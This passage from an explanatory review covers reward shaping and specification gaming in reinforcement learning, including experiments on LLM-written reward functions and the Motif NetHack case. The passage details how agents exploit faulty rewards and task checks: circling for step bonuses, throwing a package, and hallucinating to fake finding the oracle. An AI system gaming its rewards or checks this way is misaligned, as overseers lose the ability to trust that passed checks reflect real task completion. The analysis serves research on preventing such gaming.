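All this assumes that tries are independent, but in reinforcement learning earlier tries affect later ones. After the agent receives an undeserved top mark, training makes similar behaviour more likely, so the agent needs far less search to find the flaw again. *NOVA* (2026) describes a similar loop in systems that search for new knowledge, where accepted errors shape what the system generates next and lead to more of the same errors. Training can also move towards a flaw gradually. If the judge slightly overrates behaviour close to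 an exploit, each small step towards the exploit earns more reward, and the agent does not need to find it by luck.

However, an agent's successive attempts resemble one another, so a thousand of them may cover a much narrower range of behavior than a thousand independent draws. An agent that settles early on a real solution may never encounter the flaw. The 63% is therefore not a forecast for any particular training run. A run that starts well can also fail later. Skalse and colleagues cite training curves from earlier work in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

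Asking the judge several times is a weak defence because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, repeated verdicts on the same behaviour are not independent. If something about a behaviour consistently misleads the judge, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

### Why a potential cannot change the best policy

Potential-based shaping avoids the need for an accurate judge by adding the judgement in a form that leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The proof is short. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Each step adds the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one, and the return discounts later steps more heavily. The extra rewards therefore add up to

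[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. The discount is the same both times, so the two cancel. The sum collapses like a telescope, leaving

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so the same amount is subtracted from every policy's return. This argument works from any state, so the best action in each state does not change.

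The proof does not require Φ to make sense. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original, so it is one of the few rewards that pass their test when the original is the true reward. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the original reward other than rescaling it or shaping it in this way can make the agent learn a worse policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

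A ring-shaped corridor illustrates the difference numerically. The ring has 30 cells, and the goal is behind a door in the last one. On its 30th forward step, the agent can either enter the goal, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or complete the lap. The discount factor γ is 0.99. To encourage progress, a designer adds 0.02 for each forward step. This kind of bonus also appears in the DoorKey experiments in the next section.

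Circling forever now earns 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + …, which is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99), or 2.00. Entering the goal on step 30 earns 0.52 in bonuses and 0.75 for the goal after discounting, or about 1.27. The best policy is therefore to keep circling and never enter the goal.

The advice to go forward was correct, since that is the way to the goal, but the bonus was too large. Circling earns more than reaching the goal whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.0101, so 0.01 would have been safe and 0.02 is not. At γ = 0.999 the limit drops to about 0.001. A language model may correctly describe what a corridor is for and still produce a bonus above the limit.

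The same advice can be given as a potential Φ that starts at 0.40 in the starting cell, rises by 0.02 per cell to 0.98 at the door, and is 0 at the goal. Each forward step up to the door earns between 0.010 and 0.016. But in a ring the potential must fall somewhere, and the step that completes the lap takes it from 0.98 back to 0.40, which gives the agent a penalty of 0.584.

| Reward | Circling forever | Goal on step 30 |
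|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0 | 0.75 |
| With the bonus | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| With the potential | −0.40 | 0.35 |

The potential lowers both policies by 0.40, its value in the starting cell, so the goal wins by the same margin as before.

### Conditions and costs

The proof for endless episodes relied on the discounted final potential going to zero. Most training uses episodes that end, which leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N). This term depends on where the agent finishes, so it can change the best policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first adds 1,000γ to the shaped reward and entering the second adds 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent goes to the first, even though its original reward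 is lower.

Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit cut it off in an otherwise ordinary state. This takes back whatever shaping reward the agent built up along the way. (On Klassen's bicycle track, the goal's potential of 9 did no harm because there was only one place to finish and no discounting.)

A language model asked to rate a finished task will naturally give it a high mark, so the designer has to replace that rating with a potential of zero, as Müller and Kudenko do. However, this can penalize the step into the goal. If the goal reward were 1 and the state just before the goal had a potential of 2, that step would earn 1 − 2 = −1. The theorem would still hold, but an agent still learning might well avoid the goal, so Müller and Kudenko scale the potential to stay below 0.9.

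The terms must also cancel when the potential changes during training, as it does when a system keeps learning from new judgements. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they do if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. Suppose a state's potential is 0.5 when the agent arrives, and an update lowers it to 0.3 before the agent leaves. The formula must still subtract 0.5. If it subtracts 0.3, the agent keeps an extra 0.2 of reward, and training will favour states whose potential is about to fall. Devlin and Kudenko also demonstrated their result with random potentials that never converged. As another precaution, Müller and Kudenko recalculate the shaping rewards for all the steps in the agent's memory after each update, so that it always learns from a single version of the potential.

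Even when all the conditions hold, a bad potential can waste a lot of training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the agent with particular estimates of future reward. A good potential gives the agent useful starting estimates, but a bad one gives it misleading estimates that it has to correct through experience. With a limited training budget, the agent may not reach the optimal policy before training stops, even though the shaping theorem guarantees that the potential doesn't change which policy is optimal.

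There is some evidence that language models make good first guesses at potentials. The ideal potential for a state would be the reward that the best policy can still expect from there, because an agent could then pick the best action by looking only at the next reward. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, learned rewards from a language model's preferences between situations and compared them with an agent's own estimates of future reward. In three domains, the learned rewards matched the agent's estimates more closely late in training, when the agent was more skilled, than early on. However, the researchers gave these rewards directly to agents and did not test them as potentials.

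In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected experience in two game-like environments without setting a task. They had a language model comment on this experience by writing code, comparing pairs of attempts or suggesting goals. They turned the answers into potentials for reward shaping, and agents then learned a range of tasks from fewer interactions. The model judged general good sense, such as avoiding walls, without knowing which task the agent would face. Shaping suits such rough advice because the task reward still determines what counts as success.

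### Flaws that shaping leaves in place

The most important limit on shaping, which the Lego task illustrated, is that it doesn't fix a faulty reward. Suppose the goal sensor in the ring corridor is faulty, so that bumping into a certain wall on step 20 also earns 1 and ends the episode. After discounting, the exploit is worth 0.83 and the real goal 0.75. The potential lowers both by 0.40, to 0.43 and 0.35, so the exploit is still worth more, and no other potential can reverse that order.

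A good potential may make matters worse in practice. The faulty wall is on the way to the door, so an agent that heads straight for the door will reach the wall sooner than one that wanders at random. This possibility matters for the NetHack exploit, which a later section covers.

An additive reward has no such restriction. If a language model identified the wall trick as cheating and subtracted 0.2 for it, the exploit would fall to 0.66 and pursuing the real goal would become the best policy. But the same freedom also allowed the forward bonus to ruin a sound reward. Shaping makes sense if the designer trusts the task check more than the model's judgement; otherwise, an additive correction is the better choice. Neither method helps much if the task check and the model are both wrong about the same behaviour.

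A potential can still influence which solution the agent finds first. If the model rated the cells near the faulty wall poorly, the agent might avoid them, learn to use the door and not discover the exploit before training ended. That would reduce specification gaming, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and longer training or more exploration could undo it.

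## Experiments in which a language model writes the reward

A language model that writes reward code usually produces additive bonuses rather than potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared such bonuses with hand-written ones in 13 simulated environments. One agent in the study exploited the same forward-step bonus as the agent in the ring corridor.

### The DoorKey study

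Nine of the environments are grid puzzles, and four are simulated robots or running bodies. In the puzzle DoorKey-8×8, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read a description of each environment and wrote a Python function that computed a new reward at every step from the task reward, the agent's position, what the agent was carrying and a short text about what had just happened. The function could also store information during an episode, so it could give a bonus only once.

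All agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm. Some trained on the task reward alone, some on bonuses that the researchers had written and tuned, and some on the model's first draft. A fourth group trained on a draft that the model had revised up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained on the current draft for 500 episodes. The model then received its code, the agent's success rate and mean reward, and warnings about likely faults.

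In the grid puzzles, each agent's final training run lasted 3,000 episodes, and the environment's own check counted the agent's successes in the last 100. The results are averages over ten runs, and the language model wrote a new reward function for each run.

| Puzzle | Task reward only | Model's first draft | Model's revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
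| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the other three puzzles, no group succeeded more than 8% of the time. The model's rewards helped a little on two tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, but did not reliably improve running or hopping.

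On DoorKey-8×8, success depended almost entirely on which first draft of the reward the language model happened to write. Most drafts led to success nearly every time or almost never. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on the same draft, the standard deviation of their success rates was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across ten different drafts.

Harm from a bonus is easiest to detect on LavaGap, DoorKey-5×5 and FourRooms, because agents there succeed fairly often without one. The model's first drafts lowered average success on all three. The hand-written rewards clearly lowered it only on FourRooms, where they did slightly worse than the model's. The comparison slightly favors the hand-written rewards, because the researchers had tuned them, while the model wrote its first drafts without any results to work from. But even the model's revised rewards led to lower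 average success than the task reward alone on LavaGap and FourRooms.

### What was wrong with the code

Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the generated functions. In one, which they call reward flooding, small bonuses on every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey-8×8 added 0.02 for each step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a lot of reward, and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The bonus and the discount factor (0.99) were the same as in the ring corridor, where circling was the best policy.

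Another draft gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At a discount factor of 0.99, holding the key indefinitely adds up to a discounted reward of 1, more than twice the two one-time bonuses combined. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in its 500-episode trial. After three revisions, the model had dropped the per-step bonus, raised the door bonus to 0.3 and added a penalty for getting stuck. An agent trained on this version succeeded 99% of the time.

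The second common fault was incorrect use of the software. For example, some functions used the wrong numbers for actions, and others read variables that did not exist. Automatic checks found no such errors once the prompt documented every action and variable. Less often, the bonuses seemed too small to have any effect.

A better sense of what people want would not have prevented most of these faults. The drafts rewarded the right milestones, the key and the door, but the language model got the size or frequency of a bonus wrong, as the designers of the circling bicycle did, or misread an interface. The argument for language-model priors is mainly about a different fault, in which designers leave out things that people take for granted. A puzzle with one key and one door has few such things to leave out, so the DoorKey results provide little evidence about whether language models would help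 with that fault.

### A warning rule and its false alarms

One of the automatic warnings is for detected reward hacking. The system sends it to the model if the mean reward in the 500-episode trial is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. Wang and colleagues call this test a heuristic and do not treat it as proof.

The rule flags the circling agent, but it can also flag an agent that is learning well. In one revision, the model raised its milestone bonuses to 0.5 each. After that change, an agent that fetches the key and opens the door but has not yet learned to reach the goal earns 1.0 with no successes, which sets off the warning.

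In a test with three runs per setting, removing the rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and made little difference on DoorKey-8×8. Wang and colleagues conclude that false alarms had led the model to make unnecessary changes. They keep the rule partly as a safeguard on UnlockPickup, although removing it slightly raised success there too, from 21% to 25%. Three runs are too few to settle either point.

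The rule did more damage in running and hopping, which have no test of success. The system recorded a success rate of zero and mean rewards of around 2,000, so the warning appeared in every round. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Hopping agents ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes. Switching the rule off for these tasks stopped the false warnings but did not produce a reliable gain.

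The rule can also miss gaming. It gives no warning if an agent exploits a bonus but still finishes the puzzle a fifth of the time, or if the agent exploits a flaw in the task check. The number of warnings is therefore a poor measure of how often agents gamed their rewards, and Wang and colleagues do not use it that way.

### Whether revision fixes the rewards

The jump from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 cannot be attributed only to letting the model correct its mistakes, because agents with revised rewards also had up to 1,500 extra episodes of trial training, and the model received advice that it did not have for the first draft.

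Extra training explains little of the gain. Agents that trained on the task reward alone for 4,500 episodes succeeded only 4.7% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. The advice the language model received before revising its reward was more important. When it received only the success rate and mean reward, agents succeeded 68.6% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, with no diagnosis of the particular draft, raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%.

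Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison. They gave the model full documentation and the list of common mistakes from the start, so revision added only feedback on the draft itself. In each pair of runs, both agents had the same starting draft and random seed.

| Model | Puzzle | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
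| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a stricter standard that accounts for six chances of a lucky result. With ten pairs of runs and such variable outcomes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It is still clear that good information at the start prevents much of the damage, since Haiku's first drafts for DoorKey-8×8 improved from 58.3% to 79.2%.

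The comparison also weakens the main study's most striking result, in which the model's rewards reached 86.7% on KeyCorridor and hand-written rewards reached 29.2%. In the comparison, Haiku's revised rewards reached 46.5% on the same puzzle, and a five-run repeat of the original procedure reached 55.2%. The model's rewards may well be better than the hand-written ones on this puzzle, but probably by less than the main table shows.

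### Eureka and its outside metric

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later systems build on. GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's source code, excluding any existing reward code, and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains an agent on each function and scores the agents with the benchmark's task metric. It then shows GPT-4 the best function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, producing 400 reward functions for each task.

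According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

The task metric contributed greatly to these wins, because researchers used it both to select the best reward functions and to evaluate the final agents. The human rewards had the advantage of training settings tuned to suit them, but nobody searched through hundreds of variants of them. The experiment therefore compares a fixed human reward against the combination of GPT-4, a large search and an outside measure of success. In the first round, which comes closest to testing GPT-4's prior knowledge alone, its rewards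 did worse on average than the human ones, even after the metric was used to pick the best of each batch.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implemented 14 reward-writing methods in one framework and tested 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped. One of them was scoring candidate rewards by task success, which is further evidence that the metric matters.

Selecting rewards by an outside metric removes some gaming. A reward that makes an agent walk in circles scores poorly, so the search discards it, but the search is likely to keep a reward that leads the agent to exploit the metric itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task metric may not match what people want. They had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running and used the comments to guide revisions of the reward. The resulting agent ran slightly slower than Eureka's original,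 but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

They also suggest that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The model in the DoorKey study had the same weakness. Testing many versions of a reward against a reliable metric compensates for this weakness, whether a person or a model wrote the first one.

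*Text2Touch* (2025) reports a similar result for a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch. Model-written rewards outperformed a human-written one with about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code. Shorter code is easier to check for mistakes, but a reward that uses fewer variables may also leave more out, as the Lego reward did.

### When a short trial picks the wrong reward

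Systems like Eureka judge a reward by what an agent learns from it in a limited trial. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *RHYVE* that the result can depend on how skilled the agent already is. They made copies of a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the copies on the task. On a cabinet task for a simulated robot arm, these comparisons were unreliable while the agent was weak. They either gave no stable winner or favoured a reward that gave plenty of early guidance, whereas later comparisons settled on a different reward.

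Wu and colleagues therefore tried using two hand-made rewards in sequence, starting with the guiding reward and then switching to one closer to the task. Averaged over eight runs, the peak success score was 0.389, compared with 0.215 for agents that used the second reward throughout. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022, respectively.

The results for rewards written by language models are less settled. Switching raised the peak score from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another. Wu and colleagues also chose a schedule on some runs and tested it on others, but they report two different scores for this test on the first set, 0.298 and 0.125. They conclude that no single schedule works best for every set of candidates.

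These experiments measured success and did not test for gaming. Their finding still matters for screening rewards with short trials, because a weak agent may never reach the situations in which a reward can be exploited. A faulty reward may therefore pass the trial and fail only after longer training.

### Racing without an outside metric

Many tasks have no reliable metric for choosing the best agent. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues wanted agents for the video game Gran Turismo 7 that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and chose the best. One of the researchers wrote comments on this agent to guide the next round.

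The team measured how long the finished agents spent touching other cars and how long they spent off the course. They included time off the course because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, a clear case of specification gaming. They set the limit for each measure at the worst figure among five agents trained on the expert-written reward for GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent.

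All ten final agents stayed within the limits when the researcher wrote the comments, but only three of ten did when a language model wrote them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Yet GPT-4.1's choices between agents matched those of human judges 74% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79%). That level of agreement was not enough to keep the agents within the limits. The researcher's comments may have included information that the comparisons lacked, such as a fault that all the candidates shared.

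The experiment cannot show whether the expert-written reward is harder to game, because the limits came from agents trained on that reward. Those agents therefore meet the limits by definition.

### Turning model judgements into potentials

Müller and Kudenko avoided some of these risks by using a model's judgements as a potential. They compared potentials with direct rewards on the button and window tasks and on three tasks in a simulated kitchen.

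| Kitchen task | Accuracy of the model's labels | Added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | Helped | Helped |
| Top burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Helped |

Direct rewards helped on the window task but interfered with learning on the burner task, even though the burner's labels were much more accurate. The potential also helped slightly with opening a door and opening a drawer, where the labels were no better than chance.

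To test how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose error rate they controlled. They trained 20 agents on the door task at each level of accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, agents started slowly but eventually learned the task, which fits the shaping theorem. Agents learned clearly faster once 60% of the labels were right.

On the button task, agents with the potential learned even faster than agents with a human-designed reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the button. Müller and Kudenko point out that the human-designed reward was not potential-based and could lead to worse policies. If that explains the difference, the model's advantage came from the form of the reward rather than from better knowledge of the task.

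They did not measure gaming separately. They report only the true task reward the agents earned, which falls when an agent exploits faulty judgements but also when noisy rewards slow learning. Their claim that the method resists reward hacking rests mainly on the theorem.

### Comparing how exploitable the rewards are

Success rates measure how useful a reward is, but they are a weaker measure of how easily an agent can exploit it, because an agent can fail without gaming the reward and can pass a task check in an unintended way.

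*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measured the two things separately. It compared rewards written by humans, by Eureka and by the paper's own system, RDA. In RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into steps, reviews videos of the trained agents, scores each step and revises the reward to correct what went wrong. Eureka used the same model, instructions and training budget but received only numerical feedback.

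In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, which still counted as success, while the one trained with RDA's reward pushed it as instructed. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. This is some of the best evidence that a language model's understanding of a task can reduce gaming, at least when the model is shown what the agent does.

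These results call for caution because each task had only three runs, and because GPT-4.1, which graded how well the agents followed instructions, may miss the same failures as the GPT-5 model that selected the rewards. The comparison with human-written rewards is weaker still. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks after the benchmark's designers had written the rewards, so the designers could not have accounted for the new wording. Lee and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of the human-written package reward, saying in one place that the agent delivers the package by kicking or throwing it and in another that it reaches the package but does not deliver it.

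*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used human raters instead, but only two, both co-authors. They watched agents that had been trained on model-written rewards and scored with the benchmarks' own reference rewards. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, for example by flailing frantically. Two simple control programs that the researchers wrote by hand earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The reference rewards were therefore at least partly at fault, and a model-written reward that scored well against them could have the same flaw.

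In the same study, a care robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see on video, and human ratings of whether agents had completed the care tasks correlated only weakly with the benchmark's scores (0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler table-top tasks). A vision-language judge given only the video would probably have the same difficulty.

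Neither study shows whether model-written rewards are more or less exploitable than human-written ones under equal optimisation pressure. The DoorKey study comes closer on one point, because it used the same algorithm and the same amount of final training for the model's first drafts and the hand-written rewards. On the puzzles that agents could often solve anyway, the drafts did more harm overall than the hand-written rewards. But the study did not record how much of that harm came from gaming, and the hand-written rewards had been tuned.

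A fair test would give human and model designers the same information, feedback and number of revisions. Agents would then train on both kinds of reward for increasingly long periods, and people who did not know which reward an agent had used would judge its behaviour. If language-model priors leave fewer flaws to exploit, agents trained on the model-written rewards should behave as intended further into training than agents trained on the human-written ones.

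## When a language model judges progress: the NetHack experiment and similar case reports

In one experiment, a language model scored play in the dungeon game NetHack instead of writing reward code. Agents trained on its scores got a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself. On one task, they also passed the task check without doing the task, using a trick that agents trained without the language model never found.

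### How Motif turns messages into reward

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In NetHack, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game suits a language model because it prints short messages, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20% of its screens.

The researchers first trained ordinary agents to maximise the game score and saved about ten million of their observations from different stages of learning. They drew 500,000 random pairs of these observations and asked Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair was better. They prompted the model to recall information about NetHack, analyse both messages and then pick one or neither. They also instructed it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

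They then fitted a small neural network to the answers. The network gives each message m a number r(m), and it predicts that the language model will prefer message a to message b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a has a value of 2 and b has a value of 1, the predicted probability is 73%. When Llama picked neither message, fitting moved the two values closer together. The network then replaced the language model and stayed fixed while new agents trained.

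Before giving these values to an agent, the researchers changed them in two ways. They set the reward to zero for every message in the lower half of the ranking. For the rest, they used

r(m) / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so even endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times as much as the first appearance. This guards against the fault that kept the CoastRunners boat and the DoorKey agent going in circles. When the researchers removed the division, agents did get stuck in loops. They kept pursuing objects such as armour and weapons, which the language model rated highly but which the available actions did not let them use.

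The cut-off at the middle of the ranking reduces noise, but it also means that low-ranked messages carry no penalty. Messages about kicking a kitten were among the lowest ranked, yet an agent that kicks one receives neither a reward nor a penalty.

Finally, the researchers added the message reward to the task reward, with a weight on each, so the message reward is an additive bonus rather than a potential.

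### What the prior got right

Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The prompt had mentioned the score and ways of raising it, which makes this result less surprising. Motif still worked well, though less so, when the prompt gave no hints about the game.

Motif helped even more where rewards were rare. In two tasks, the environment gave a reward only when the agent reached the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added bonus for novelty. Agents with Motif's reward made significant progress, even without the task reward.

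A high score in NetHack doesn't necessarily mean good play. The aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters repeatedly. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also looked at how their agents behaved. Agents trained on the score rushed downwards into danger. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which the researchers consider closer to how people play. But the competition agents also killed many monsters, so this evidence is ambiguous.

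The treatment of pets is a clearer sign of human-like judgement. Each player starts with a pet that helps to fight monsters and pick up objects. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time, though this varied widely (±25 percentage points). The cut-off had removed all penalties from Motif's reward, including any for attacking the pet, so the improvement may come mostly from no longer rewarding such attacks.

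This restraint also depended on the prompt. Another version of the prompt told the language model to prefer agents that engage in combat. Agents trained on the resulting reward killed 150% more monsters than agents trained with the prompt that gave no hints. But the new reward also encouraged attacks on the pet, which had ranked near the bottom under the default prompt. The combat prompt ruled out collecting gold and going downstairs but did not mention pets. A person would probably have understood "combat" to exclude attacking pets, and a language-model prior is supposed to supply that kind of unstated understanding.

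### The oracle task

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The environment gave a reward of 50 for this and nothing for progress on the way. The environment counted the agent as successful if the oracle's symbol was on a square near the agent's own.

No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. In the blog post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro reports that agents trained on the task reward alone learned nothing and that agents trained on Motif's reward alone never found the oracle. Agents trained on the sum of the two passed the check about 30% of the time. (Dharna and colleagues put this at 40% without explaining the difference. The lower figure appears in both the original paper and D'Oro's post, so it is the safer one to use.)

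The researchers watched the successful games and saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed it and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as random other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

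A commenter on the post who knew the game doubted this account. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so an agent would have to stand beside one for around 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long. One of the lead researchers looked into it and found that the agent had a safer method. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without any game time passing, so the monster cannot attack. If every type is equally likely, about 885 presses give a 90% chance of seeing the oracle.

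The researchers also varied the prompt and the task check.

| Training | What the agents did on the oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned nothing |
| Motif's reward only | Played carefully but never found the oracle |
| Both | Passed the check about 30% of the time, by hallucinating |
| Both, with a reworded prompt | Went down the dungeon to look for the oracle |
| Both, with a check that rejects hallucinated success | Found the real oracle, but succeeded less often |

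The reworded prompt asked for nearly the same thing as the original. It told the language model to comment on its uncertainty, asked which text was more likely to show improvement, and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The new wording changed some of the model's preferences, which changed the reward and ultimately the agent's whole strategy. The two prompts led to no significant difference in performance on the score task, so a designer who compared them only on that task would not have known that the wording could change the agent's strategy.

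The prior could also support the intended solution. When the stricter check closed the loophole, agents trained on the same two kinds of reward learned to reach the real oracle some of the time, which earlier methods had not achieved.

### Where the fault lay

The flaw was in the task check. The designers wanted the agent to reach the oracle, but the check only tested whether something that looked like the oracle was nearby. The simulated hand in front of the camera had fooled its human judge in much the same way. Turning Motif's reward into a potential would not have removed the exploit, because potential-based shaping does not correct a faulty task reward.

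The flaw in the check existed before anyone added a language model. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not exploit it because they were too weak to find any way to pass the check, so the lack of exploitation was no evidence that the check was sound.

The language model's prior helped the agent gain the skills it needed to use the trick. The agent has to survive for thousands of turns and win a fight with a particular monster, and Motif's reward encouraged survival and fighting. The language model's judgement seems to have been essential. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value, the agent made no meaningful progress on this task. Agents trained with several standard bonuses for exploring new situations also made no meaningful progress.

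Motif may also have rewarded some of the steps directly. Its highest-ranked messages included reports of killing monsters and offers to let the player eat a corpse, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" The researchers did not test whether these rewards led the agent to the yellow mold. But the language model did not propose the trick, as a commenter who had spoken to one of the researchers pointed out under the post. The model had only compared messages in advance, and the reinforcement learning algorithm found the trick.

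The last step went against the prior, because the agent had to leave the monster alone and Motif's reward favours fighting. The agent could still learn to do this because of the reward weights. In the settings that the researchers list, passing the check added 500 to the agent's reward (50 multiplied by a weight of 10), while a message with a value of 1 added only 0.1 on its first appearance. Once an agent had passed the check by chance a few times, the language model's preference for fighting hardly mattered.

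A larger model, which knows more about the game, may have made the problem worse. The researchers repeated the oracle task with two smaller versions of Llama 2, and agents passed the check much more consistently with the largest one. They don't report how agents with the smaller models passed. With the largest model and the default prompt, agents usually passed by hallucinating, so some of the improvement was probably specification gaming. Agents with larger models also reached the third dungeon level more successfully, and the researchers report no exploit for that task.

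### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the general problem misalignment by composition, meaning bad behaviour that appears when a designer combines two rewards that each lead to good behaviour alone. D'Oro writes that one might naively expect the sum of two such rewards to be just as harmless.

This expectation can fail in at least two ways. Suppose an agent can choose between three plans: A and B, which are acceptable, and C, which is harmful.

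| Plan | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 14 |

An agent trained on Reward 1 chooses A, one trained on Reward 2 chooses B, and one trained on their sum chooses C. Adding the rewards causes the harm, and would do so however well the agent optimised each one separately.

In NetHack, the task reward already gave 50 for a hallucinated oracle before any other reward was added. Agents trained on the task reward alone behaved harmlessly only because they failed to learn. Calling this behaviour aligned is generous, and D'Oro's post also describes it as incompetent. A much stronger learning algorithm might well have found the same trick with the task reward alone. Combining the task reward with another reward mattered because it joined a faulty goal to the skills needed to exploit it.

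To avoid the harm in the table, a designer has to examine how the rewards trade off against each other. The trade-off was not the problem in the NetHack case, where the designer has to look for flaws in the task check that a more skilful agent could reach. Testing each reward separately would not have revealed either problem.

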